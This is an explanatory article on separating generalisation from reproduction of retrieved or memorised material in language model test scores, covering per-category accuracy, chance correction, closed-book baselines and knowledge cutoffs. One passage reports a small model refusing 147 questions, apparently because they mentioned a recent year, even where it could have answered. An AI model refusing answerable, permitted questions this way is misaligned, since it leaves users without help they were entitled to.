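# Telling generalisation from retrieval in language model evaluations: accuracy by category and the coverage of the retrieval base

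## What it means to generalise or to reproduce, with a worked table

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of writing. In many systems built on such models, a search program first finds documents or solved examples that resemble the user's question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. To measure how well it works, they give the system a test with known answers and calculate the share it gets right, often broken down by subject.

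A model may answer a question on such a test correctly because it can handle questions unlike any it has seen, or because the search program retrieved the answer or a solved question so similar that little work remained. The score is the same in both cases, but a system that can handle unfamiliar questions should also do well on new kinds of cases, while one that relies on retrieval will do well only if its store covers them.

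### Two explanations and the ground between them

Here, a model generalises when it answers a question correctly without having had access to the answer or a close variant of the question. It reproduces when it answers by repeating or lightly adapting an example, label or passage from its training data or prompt.

Both definitions are more precise than common usage. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines generalisation roughly as the ability to apply knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. Its review of 449 papers found no real agreement on which kinds of generalisation matter or how to test for them. Reproduction is usually called memorisation, and a prominent definition of it, according to *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), covers only word-for-word output of training text. That is too narrow for a system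 with retrieval, because it excludes lightly altered copies and anything the model copies from its prompt without having memorised it.

Suppose the store holds a solved question about a seller who delivered machine parts ten days late, with the recorded answer that the buyer's claim succeeds. A test question might change only the names and the number of days, in which case the model can repeat the stored answer. A harder question might add a clause that excuses delay when a port closes. The stored question still helps because it shows the central issue in the dispute, but its answer is wrong for the new case and the model has to adapt it. The store may hold nothing useful for a question about who pays when debris from a satellite hits a ship.

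In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) set out a similar scale for factual questions. At the lowest level, a model recalls the answer to a question it saw in training. At the next, it answers a new question whose answer occurs in the training data. At the highest, both question and answer are new. Repeated questions also vary in how closely they match the training version. Of 100 that the researchers examined by hand, 81 differed by only a word or two, as with "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" and the same question about "the movie the wall". Another 14 required the model to recognise a paraphrase. The other five required more than that. For example, one test question asked on which North Sea island St Aidan and St Cuthbert both lived, while the training version asked for an island with a monastery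 that shares its name with a folk-rock band.

We also can't tell from the output alone where an answer belongs on the scale. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can perfectly complete a predictable sequence, such as a run of numbered entries, without having seen it. The text then matches a source exactly, even though the model worked from a pattern. Conversely, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which models patch together partly overlapping passages, so the result need not match any single source.

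In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) define memorisation as learning that involves little generalisation, and say that no clear boundary separates the two. A model may have read that a certain student works under a certain professor, and elsewhere that the professor teaches at a certain university. If it then names the student's university correctly, its response alone doesn't show whether it combined the two facts or had read the answer outright.

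Older theory treated generalisation and memorisation as rivals, even as mutually exclusive. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes that view and some evidence against it, including findings that memorising a few rare examples can improve performance on new ones. So a model may well reproduce the answer to one question and generalise to answer another, and a test score averages over both.

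Some answers meet neither definition. A model may work out an answer from scratch even though its prompt contains a near-identical solved question. This is not reproduction, but it does not count as generalisation either, because a close variant was available, so the answer provides no evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar questions.

### How a run with retrieval works

The store from which the search program fetches material for the prompt is the retrieval base. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, write out the procedure formally. In outline:

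1. An embedding model, a smaller network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector), converts every item in the base. Texts with similar meaning get vectors that lie close together.
2. When a question *q* arrives, the same embedding model converts it too.
3. The search program compares the question's vector with every stored vector and ranks the items. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**, that is, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|), which is 1 when they point the same way.
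4. It takes the *k* highest-ranked items, where *k* is a small number such as five or ten.
5. It joins those items and the question into one prompt, and the model answers.

Some systems replace the vectors with BM25, an older formula that scores items by the words they share with the question and corrects for item length. In either version, the fourth step has no threshold, so the program returns the *k* best matches even when all of them are poor. If the base has nothing on the question's subject, the program still attaches *k* items about other subjects.

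What counts as reproduction depends on what the retrieval base holds. A base of documents holds statutes, manuals or encyclopaedia pages, and the model has to find the relevant fact and apply it. A base of labelled examples holds questions with their answers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, call each example in the prompt a demonstration and write it as a pair (*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*), so the model receives *q₁a₁ … qₖaₖ* followed by the new question. With documents, a model reproduces by copying a statement, but with demonstrations it can simply repeat *aᵢ* without regard to the subject.

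The word "retrieval" can confuse readers because it covers fetching both outside evidence and solved examples. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had a model extract causes and events from aircraft accident reports. They retrieved annotated reports as demonstrations and supplied no outside evidence about the accident in question. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, likewise use the label RAG for fetching five solved examples from a pool of 100 to 300.

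A comparison from programming suggests that a worked example can reveal much more than a description. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, collected coding tasks that a model had failed three times out of three because they needed a library function too new for it. The model solved 67.2% of the tasks when the prompt included usage examples of the function, 50.0% when it included the function's source code, and 3.2% when it included a prose description of what the function does. Substituting new examples that had not been used to build the tasks lowered the scores but did not change the main findings.

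The natural comparison for any of these systems is a closed-book run, which repeats the test with retrieval switched off so that the model answers from what it learned in training. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) compares the closed-book answer, *f*(*q*), with the answer when the correct documents are supplied by hand, *f*(*q*, *D*), and the answer when the model is given whatever the search program found, *f*(*q*, *C*). A model that does well with *D* and badly with *C* can use the evidence, so the problem is the search.

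### What each explanation predicts

Suppose two subjects are equally difficult, but the retrieval base holds many examples for one and none for the other. If the model succeeds by reproducing retrieved examples, retrieval should raise its score on the first subject well above its closed-book score. Its score on the second should stay the same, or fall if the model copies labels from irrelevant examples. If the model generalises, it should do about equally well on both. The model could also be reproducing its training data, in which case its closed-book score would be high on subjects that data covers well, whatever the retrieval base contains.

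Language models sometimes copy answers from their prompts. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) asked two language models to judge product reviews and included a labelled copy of the test review among the demonstrations. GPT-J, a model from 2021, repeated the copy's label 90.8% of the time when it was correct and 73.9% of the time when it was wrong. Both models are old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

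More recent work finds both predicted patterns in the same base models. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on tasks such as translation, with solved examples in the prompt. They then tested the models on inputs that ranged from unrelated to the prompt's examples to nearly identical to them. Models trained with randomly chosen examples scored almost the same across the range. Models trained with the most similar examples improved as similarity rose, but in most settings they did worse than the first group when no similar example was available. Training therefore partly determines how much a model relies on similar examples, so this reliance has to be measured for each system.

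Even a subject with no stored examples could gain from retrieval, because examples from other subjects can show the model which answers are allowed. Demonstrations show what an answer should look like, whatever their content. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance fell only marginally.

Examples from a different data set can also improve a model's reasoning or harm it. Liu, Li and colleagues tested models on logic puzzles with demonstrations drawn only from a different data set of formal proofs. The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), gained 12.3 percentage points over its score without demonstrations. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 0.3 points with examples selected using embeddings and lost 19.3 with examples selected using BM25.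 The large model's gain is generalisation by the definition above, though the model needed proofs in its prompt to achieve it.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret for subjects that the retrieval base covers. Krazius and colleagues gave each of six data sets its own pool of 300 examples and compared accuracy with and without retrieval on 200 test questions per data set. With retrieval, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 66.0% on school mathematics and from 78.0% to 85.5% on detecting logical fallacies. It fell from 66.5% to 66.0% on a navigation task, a difference of one question, and from 90.0% to 87.5% on yes-or-no reading comprehension. Every pool was the same size, so the number of stored examples cannot explain why the effect of retrieval varied between data sets.

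### An invented test of 240 legal questions

The numbers in the table below are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A system answers 240 legal questions from six fields. Its retrieval base holds 500 labelled examples, and for each question the search program searches all 500, whatever their field. Every question has the same four possible answers, such as "the claim succeeds" or "the claim fails". The last column shows the results of a predictor that uses no language model and returns the label of the nearest stored example.

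| Field | Test questions | Stored examples | Correct, closed-book | Correct, with retrieval | Correct, by direct copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 80 | 220 | 48 | 68 | 64 |
| Employment | 60 | 150 | 36 | 48 | 45 |
| Tax | 50 | 90 | 25 | 33 | 28 |
| Family | 30 | 40 | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| Maritime | 12 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Space | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **240** | **500** | **134** | **178** | **154** |

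Reproduction is much easier in the invented test because the questions share a set of answers, so a neighbour's label is a usable answer. Real tests of legal knowledge often work differently. In Bar Exam QA, a data set that *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) built from American bar examination questions and paired with about 900,000 passages of text, each question has its own four options, so the correct letter for a similar question is no guide to the next one. Retrieval has also done little for scores on that material. *L-MARS* (2025) reports 328 correct answers out of 594 for a model without retrieval, and 332 or 323 with it, depending on the search service.

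Overall, retrieval raises the invented system's number of correct answers from 134 to 178, and the rows of the table show how.

One interpretation is that the system generalises to maritime law. The retrieval base contains no maritime examples, yet correct answers rise from 6 to 9 out of 12, a gain of 25 percentage points. The gain is the same in contract law, for which the base contains 220 examples.

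By the same reading, the system fails on space law. It answers 4 of 8 questions correctly without retrieval and only 2 with it. The retrieved examples may have misled it.

A third possible interpretation is that retrieval helps only where examples exist. Among the four fields with examples, the gain falls with the number of examples, from 25 points in contract law to 20 in employment, 16 in tax and 10 in family law. In the two fields without examples, the combined number of correct answers rises only from 10 to 11 out of 20. But this interpretation conflicts with the one based on maritime law, where three more answers were correct even though there were no examples.

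## What accuracy by category shows and what it hides

A category table divides a test's questions into groups, usually by subject, and gives the accuracy for each group. In the invented legal test, 33 correct answers to 50 tax questions give an accuracy of 66%. Deciding which group a question belongs to is harder than calculating the accuracy, and explaining why one group scores higher than another is harder still.

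### Assigning questions to categories

Test authors often label their own questions. Evaluators who combine tests from different authors need one set of labels for all of them, and may have a language model assign the labels. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing tests with about 839,000 questions in ten languages. A small fine-tuned model gives each question one or more of 64 narrow subjects, grouped under six broad ones. The model's labels included the right one for 87.1% of questions whose subject was already known. A person also checked a harder sample of questions with several labels. On that sample, the model's F1 score, which drops for both wrong and missing labels, was 0.835 for broad subjects and 0.754 for narrow ones.

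Some of this disagreement comes from the subjects themselves. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared the categories GPT-5.2 chose for 3,044 exam questions with existing and hand-assigned ones, and the categories matched on 85.1% of the questions. Law was hard to classify because it can count as one of the humanities or as a social science. The researchers compared tests only by broad category because the narrow subject labels were too noisy.

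Finer labels also leave fewer questions in each category. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many fields, has 182 questions labelled as physics. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the number is 228 if narrower labels such as biophysics and atmospheric physics are included. Two evaluators could therefore report different physics scores for the same set of model answers.

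An evaluation needs a rule for questions that fit two categories. It can assign each question to one category or count it in every category it fits. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) does the latter, counting each task once under every ability it involves. The category totals then no longer add up to the size of the test, and one well-answered task can raise several averages at once.

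The way an evaluator assigns questions to categories can change the accuracy of a small category. Suppose that three of the nine maritime questions the invented system answered correctly with retrieval were about sailors' wages. If the evaluator moved them to employment law, maritime accuracy would fall from 75% to 67%, while employment accuracy would rise only from 80% to 81%.

### Why a category's name is a poor guide to familiarity

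Some of the twelve maritime questions in the invented test may closely resemble stored examples, even though none of those examples is labelled maritime, because the search is not limited to one field. For instance, a question about cargo that reached port ten days late may be very similar to a stored contract case about late machine parts. The rise in maritime accuracy from 50% to 75% could therefore come from contract examples that happened to be similar. An unusual contract question, on the other hand, may have no close match among the 220 contract examples.

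Whole tests also contain questions outside their advertised subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65.1% of the English questions in BenchHub fell outside the subjects advertised for their tests. ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) group questions by how similarly a model predicts their answers, rather than by given labels. They argue that human categories may be incomplete or too coarse to capture what drives a model's performance. The groups are specific to each model, though, and may change with the clustering method.

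An experiment in *WILDS* (2020) shows how badly category scores can mislead. The researchers trained a language model to predict star ratings from reviews in four product categories: books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It scored 75.4% on new reviews from those categories, but 83.1% on beauty products and 91.2% on gift cards, neither of which it had trained on. The reviews in those two categories were presumably easier to rate.

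Clothing reviews were also new to the model, and its 75.2% accuracy on them looked normal next to the 75.4%. But a model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0%, so unfamiliarity had lowered accuracy by about eight points, which a table of scores by category would not have shown. The same comparison showed a loss of two points for pet supplies and little or none for most other categories. Some of the comparison models were trained on far fewer reviews, which may have hidden further losses.

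### Difficulty and the number of options

Difficulty is hard to separate from familiarity because both affect the same score. *ListQA* (2026), a test whose answers are lists of facts, found that travel was the easiest topic and lifestyle the hardest for every model it compared. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in the data rather than in any particular model. That is plausible, but models trained on similar text would also share gaps, so their agreement does not rule out training exposure as the cause.

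The number of answer options is easier to deal with. Someone who guesses at random gets 50% on questions with two options and 10% on questions with ten. Let *a* be accuracy and *c* the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at the rest, then

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which rearranges to *k* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

The chance-normalised score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect result. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% with two answer options, 47% with four and 56% with ten. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, applies the same correction as a penalty, so with four options each wrong answer loses a third of a point.

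Every question in the invented legal test has four options, so the correction does not change the order of the fields. But it shows that the system's 25% on space law with retrieval is no better than guessing.

When the number of options varies within a category, the corrected score depends on whether the correction for chance comes before or after averaging. If half the questions in a category have two options and half have ten, a model that answers all the ten-option questions correctly and guesses on the rest will score about 75%. Average chance is 30%, so applying the formula to the category average gives 64%. *MuseBench* (2026) corrects each question before averaging, which gives 50%, the share of questions the model answers without guessing.

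### What PROOF found in 14 domains

In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) used the chance-normalised score to compare 18 open models on 16,637 multiple-choice questions that they generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Most questions have twelve options but some have as few as five, so the researchers calculated the accuracy expected from guessing separately for each question. Overall, it was 8.64%.

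The strongest model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 57.59% of the questions correctly, or 53.6% after correction for guessing. The weakest answered 6.58% correctly, or −2.25% after correction. It scored below chance because "I don't know" was one of the options and it chose that most of the time. A negative score of this kind reflects how often the model abstains as well as its knowledge.

The researchers also sorted the questions into 14 non-overlapping domains. For each domain, they averaged accuracy over its classes (the kinds of thing the questions concern) so that a class with many questions could not dominate. Every model scored at least 19.3 points higher in its best domain than in its worst. The gap was 36.4 points for Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, which scored 45.37% overall.

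The models also had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Psychology and behaviour was the best domain for 17 of the 18 models, and media, information and communication was the worst for 14. Chetvergov and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training data, how plausible the wrong options were and how the categories were defined, but their data cannot separate these causes.

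PROOF is a closed-book test, so these gaps appeared without any retrieval base. A system could therefore score 20 or 30 points higher in the categories its retrieval base covers than in the others, even if retrieval contributed nothing.

Domain scores can also depend on the settings that control how a model chooses among likely next words. Chetvergov and colleagues reran a tenth of the questions while varying these settings. The largest change was in Ministral-8B, whose 14 domain scores moved by an average of 16.8 points. Two category tables are comparable only if the evaluators used the same settings for both.

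### Answer formats and faulty answer keys

Some tests mix question formats that have different chance scores. In *FactoryBench* (2026), random guessing averages 50% on questions that call for several true-or-false judgements and 25% on questions with one right option out of four, so a raw score of 50% is evidence of knowledge only in the second format. The chance correction puts scores from both formats on one scale.

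But the correction assumes that a model which does not know the answer guesses among all the options, when it may be able to rule some out. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much this helps. They took several questions on one topic, put all their options into a single list and asked models to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should do equally well in both formats, but one that relies on elimination should do worse with the combined list because it has many more plausible options to reject.

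Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, fell from 72.5% to 51.8% when the number of options per question rose from ten to thirty, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%. Chance explains little of Gemma's drop, since its chance-normalised score still fell from 69% to 50%. The length of the list does not seem to be the cause either. When the researchers filled the list on another test, QuALITY, with correct answers to unrelated questions, no model scored below its ordinary multiple-choice result. So if the wrong options in one category are easy to dismiss, a weaker model's score there will overstate its ability.

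The rate of errors in the answer key also varies between categories. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts recheck 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an older exam-style test. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions were faulty, but found faults in 57% of the virology sample. Without the faulty questions, Llama 3.1 405B's virology score rose from 57% to 93%, and its rank rose from sixteenth to first.

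Newer tests have similar faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected many questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average over the whole test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the corrected questions. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science. Low scores in these subjects on the original test were therefore partly due to errors in the answer key.

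Errors in the answer key could also make copying look like skill. If the stored examples and the test questions come from the same source, they may share the same labelling mistakes. A model that repeats a stored label would then get credit for a wrong answer, while one that worked out the right answer would be marked wrong.

### Averaging over questions or over categories

The overall score of the invented system is an average over questions: 178 correct answers out of 240, or 74.2%. Contract law supplies a third of the questions and so a third of the weight, while space law supplies one thirtieth. An average over categories gives each field the same weight:

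(85% + 80% + 66% + 60% + 75% + 25%) / 6 = 65.2%.

The choice of average also affects how useful retrieval appears. Without retrieval, the system scores 55.8% averaged over questions and 53.3% averaged over fields, so retrieval adds 18.3 points to the question average and 11.8 to the field average. The gain is larger in the question average because the fields with the most questions also have the most stored examples. When the same subjects dominate the test and the retrieval base, averaging over questions favours a system that reproduces stored examples.

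Equal weights also have a drawback, since a sixth of the final score then depends on only eight space questions, which is a weak basis. If the system had answered two more of them correctly, the average over fields would have risen by 4.2 points and the average over questions by 0.8.

Which average is appropriate depends on its use. The average over questions estimates accuracy on future questions if the categories appear in the same proportions as in the test. The average over categories gives each category equal weight, however rarely it comes up. Both are easy to publish, and a large difference between them suggests that the overall score mainly describes the biggest categories.

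### A reversal

Differences in difficulty can make a comparison misleading, not just unclear. Suppose another invented test has 100 questions from categories the retrieval base covers and 100 from categories it does not. An evaluator also divides the questions into easy and hard.

| | Covered categories | Uncovered categories |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
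| **All questions** | **76 of 100 (76%)** | **54 of 100 (54%)** |

Overall, the system does 22 points better in covered categories, which looks like strong evidence that it reproduces stored examples. Yet it does five points worse in them on easy questions and five points worse on hard ones. Both sets of figures are right. The covered categories consist mostly of easy questions and the uncovered ones mostly of hard questions, so the totals compare two different mixtures:

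- covered: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%
- uncovered: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 45% = 54%

If the uncovered categories had the same mixture as the covered ones, they would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 45% = 81%. The difference in difficulty therefore shifts the comparison by 27 points in favour of the covered categories. This hides the fact that the uncovered categories score five points higher whenever both have the same mixture.

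Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, a name that *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces to a 1972 paper by Blyth. The best-known case concerns admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. *Nonparametric Distributed Learning Architecture for Big Data* (2015) reports that the university admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, but the figures for individual departments showed no comparable bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

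Pooling can also hide an effect without reversing it. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to show less of one social bias makes other biases worse. The pooled results showed no such effect, but results for questions with ambiguous contexts were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

Splitting by difficulty helps only if the difficulty labels do not depend on retrieval. If the evaluator calls a question easy because systems with retrieval usually answer it correctly, some questions will count as easy because the retrieval base covers them. Comparing covered with uncovered questions at the same difficulty level will then remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Ratings by people who have not seen the retrieval base avoid this problem. Even with such ratings, the five-point differences in the table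 are weak evidence, since the difference for easy questions is a single answer out of 20.

### How the mix of subjects changes results

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested how much the choice of subjects affects scores on real questions. The researchers drew 1,000-question tests from BenchHub in four ways and repeated the process 100 times. One method drew questions at random, one balanced the subjects, and two copied the subject mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, which are both widely used for general comparisons of models. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena.

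Across the four methods, the average score of a typical model varied by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean. The largest shift for any model was 7.3 points, in Korean. Shifts of this size can change the ranking of models with similar scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored highest on a test designed around a legal chatbot, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B scored highest on the balanced test.

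The ranking of the models also depended on the subject. Among the 15 models in the study, 29.5% of pairs had the opposite order in science from the one they had in the art and sports category. Models with nearly equal total scores could have different strengths. In English, pairs with total scores within five points of each other had a median difference of 1.2 points overall, but typically differed by 4.7 points within a subject.

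Because a model assigned the subject labels, the researchers checked whether labelling errors could have produced these results. They deliberately changed up to 30% of the labels. The ranking of models within each subject stayed almost the same, but the share of pairs that changed places fell from 29.5% to between 15.6% and 18.8%. Wrong labels mix the categories and make them look more alike, so the true differences between subjects are probably somewhat larger than reported.

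### What a category table can establish

A category table can show that a system's accuracy is uneven on a given test and where it is lowest. A buyer can also use it to estimate accuracy for a different mix of questions, by multiplying each category's accuracy by its expected share and adding the results. If a firm expects 40% of its questions to concern maritime law, 40% space law and 20% contract law, the invented system's estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% + 0.2 × 85% = 57%, far below its overall 74.2%. The small samples in the test limit the estimate's precision, and the calculation assumes that the firm's questions in each field resemble those in the test.

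The table cannot show why accuracy is high or low. The system could have scored 85% in contract law because the questions were easy, the wrong options were weak, the model had seen the questions in training, or it copied labels from the 220 stored examples. Comparing each field's accuracy with its closed-book score narrows the possible explanations, because the questions, options and answer key stay the same and only the retrieved material changes.

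## What the model already knew before retrieval

A language model's training data act as a second retrieval base. The model can't search them while it answers, but it has learned facts, phrases and sometimes whole solved questions from them, and it has learned more about some subjects than others. Developers rarely publish these data, so in the invented legal test the evaluator can see that the retrieval base contains no maritime examples but can't count the maritime cases the model read in training. The closed-book score is slight evidence that it read some. Without retrieval, the system answered 6 of the 12 maritime questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give about 3.

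### How familiarity varies between subjects

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with 1,094 closed-book questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree. They took web documents that a standard quality filter rejects, looked for contradictory pairs, and kept the cases where independent sources supported both versions. For instance, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. A model achieves "complete recall" only if it gives both versions and nothing false, which is much harder than giving one accepted answer.

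Averaged over the models in the study, complete recall was 38.7% for people, organisations and events, 22.7% for news and public information, 12.0% for government and civic affairs, and 6.2% for consumer products and services. On another 62.1% of the consumer questions, models gave one of the two versions without errors, so they recalled at least one version about 68% of the time. On an ordinary test with one accepted answer, they could therefore appear to recall this category quite well.

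Pan and colleagues think the differences partly reflect how often each kind of fact appears in training data. Developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training mixtures, which favours prominent people and organisations over product prices and vote counts. The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, so they counted supporting documents in a public web corpus. Complete recall rose by about 15 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of documents supporting the less common version. This is only an association, and each model's training data may differ from the corpus.

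How well the training data covers a category also limits how much retrieval can add. A system that already answers 90% of the questions in a category correctly can gain at most 10 percentage points there, however many examples the retrieval base holds. Retrieval may therefore improve accuracy less in one category than in another because the model was already more accurate there without it, even if the retrieved material is equally good in both.

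### What a closed-book run removes

An evaluator can measure much of the model's prior knowledge with a closed-book run, in which the model answers without retrieval. The retrieval gain is the accuracy with retrieval minus the closed-book accuracy.

The correction for what the model already knew can be large. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on 70 to 100 questions from each of three retrieval benchmarks. Without any documents, it correctly answered 50.0% of the HotpotQA questions, 62.9% of the WikiHop questions and 75.0% of the QASC questions. With the correct documents, its scores rose to 83.8%, 82.9% and 93.0%, so the documents added only 18 points on QASC.

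Prior knowledge also hid differences between retrieval systems. Four systems that used GPT-5 scored within three points of each other on HotpotQA. The researchers then replaced the people, places and other named things in the questions and documents with invented ones, and the same systems scored between 29.7% and 47.3%. GPT-5's closed-book score fell to 1.4%. The procedure discards any question that a model answers without documents in three tries, which partly explains the low closed-book score but not the wider spread between systems.

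The retrieval gain is the number of wrong answers that retrieval corrects minus the number of correct answers it spoils. In the invented test, the gain of three correct maritime answers could mean that retrieval corrected three and spoiled none, or corrected five and spoiled two. An evaluator who keeps every answer from the runs with and without retrieval can count the corrected and spoiled answers separately. If the system answers a question correctly in both runs, its answer with retrieval may have come from the model's memory, the retrieved text or both.

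### What it leaves in place

A model can give a wrong closed-book answer even if it has learned the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what three open models express with what they store. The study measured how often each model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, first using the probabilities it assigned to the text and then using its internal computations. The internal measure showed 40% more knowledge on average. For some questions, it ranked the correct answer first every time, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

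Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on how the question is put. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes a model that can name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but can't name the band when given the club. Models did not have this trouble with reversed questions when they only had to pick the answer from several options. The study covered 13 models and suggests that the right context can bring out facts that a model otherwise fails to recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for this kind of failure by giving the model only the first piece of the answer and letting it complete the rest.

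Retrieving a stored contract case about a late delivery might lead the model to recall a shipping rule from its training. The maritime score would then rise because of retrieval, although the retrieval base contained no maritime law and the model had worked out nothing new.

Prior knowledge can also change how much a model gains from the same documents. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two versions of one collection of documents, with 1,200 matching questions. One version uses real names and the other invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The facts otherwise connect in the same way. Let *R* be the score with real names and *S* the score with invented ones, with the subscript 0 for a closed-book run and 1 for a run with retrieval. The difference between the two retrieval gains is

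(*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*S*₁ − *S*₀) = (*R*₁ − *S*₁) − (*R*₀ − *S*₀).

If subtracting the closed-book score removed every effect of prior knowledge, the retrieval gain would be the same with real and invented names. Gu and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched the correct answer. Closed-book scores were about 20 with real names and close to 0 with invented ones. When the system searched once before answering, the retrieval gain was 4.0 points larger with real names for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and reasoning, the gain was smaller with real names, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively.

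Familiarity with a subject therefore seems to leave less for retrieval to add, but it can also help the system find the right documents. The search program, which itself relied on a language model, found fewer of the necessary documents when the names were invented. A closed-book run can't show which effect is stronger in a given category.

The closed-book score also depends on the prompt. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform, which redrew the country's administrative map. Most models that knew about the reform gave the old answer unless the question named the reform. Many systems also insert the current date into instructions that users don't see, and *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that changing this date moved scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 6%. The closed-book and retrieval runs should therefore use the same wording and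 the same fixed date, or part of the measured retrieval gain may come from differences in the prompt.

### Well-known, obscure and recent facts

Evaluators often try to avoid prior knowledge by asking about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly end. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) introduced ConfabQA, a test that shows how well this date predicts what a model knows. Its 784 questions cover four domains, and each is about a well-known fact from before the cutoff, an obscure fact from before the cutoff, or a later event.

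Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answered 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the later ones. Without the obscure questions, the test would make facts from before the cutoff look almost the same as facts the model knew. The answers to the obscure questions were probably in the training data, but the model missed two thirds of them. For example, it named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

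The domains differed widely:

| Domain | Correct, before the cutoff | Correct, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| History | 54 of 70 (77.1%) | 13 of 127 (10.2%) |
| Culture | 42 of 68 (61.8%) | 23 of 121 (19.0%) |
| Cinema | 19 of 71 (26.8%) | 9 of 121 (7.4%) |
| Science | 25 of 87 (28.7%) | 50 of 119 (42.0%) |

In science, the model did better on the later questions than on the earlier ones. Kazei traces this to a few questions about Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose answers the model apparently learned in post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an evaluator would have to drop about 22 of the 50 correct later answers to make the two scores equal.

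Of the 488 later questions, 107 concern facts that the test itself dates to before the stated cutoff. The older science questions may also have been harder, since one of them asks for the mean lifetime of a subatomic particle in microseconds.

The low scores on later questions do not all reflect missing knowledge either. The model declined to answer 147 questions, all from the later group, where nearly every question names a year. Kazei concludes that the date triggers the refusal. A model may therefore decline a question because it mentions 2025, even if the model could have answered it.

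Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated when models' knowledge of particular sources ends, and found dates that differed greatly from the official ones. One reason was that newer crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, so a model may know an outdated version of a source. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The only strict limit is the model's release date, provided the developer does not later add newer information to its instructions.

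### Searching or verifying

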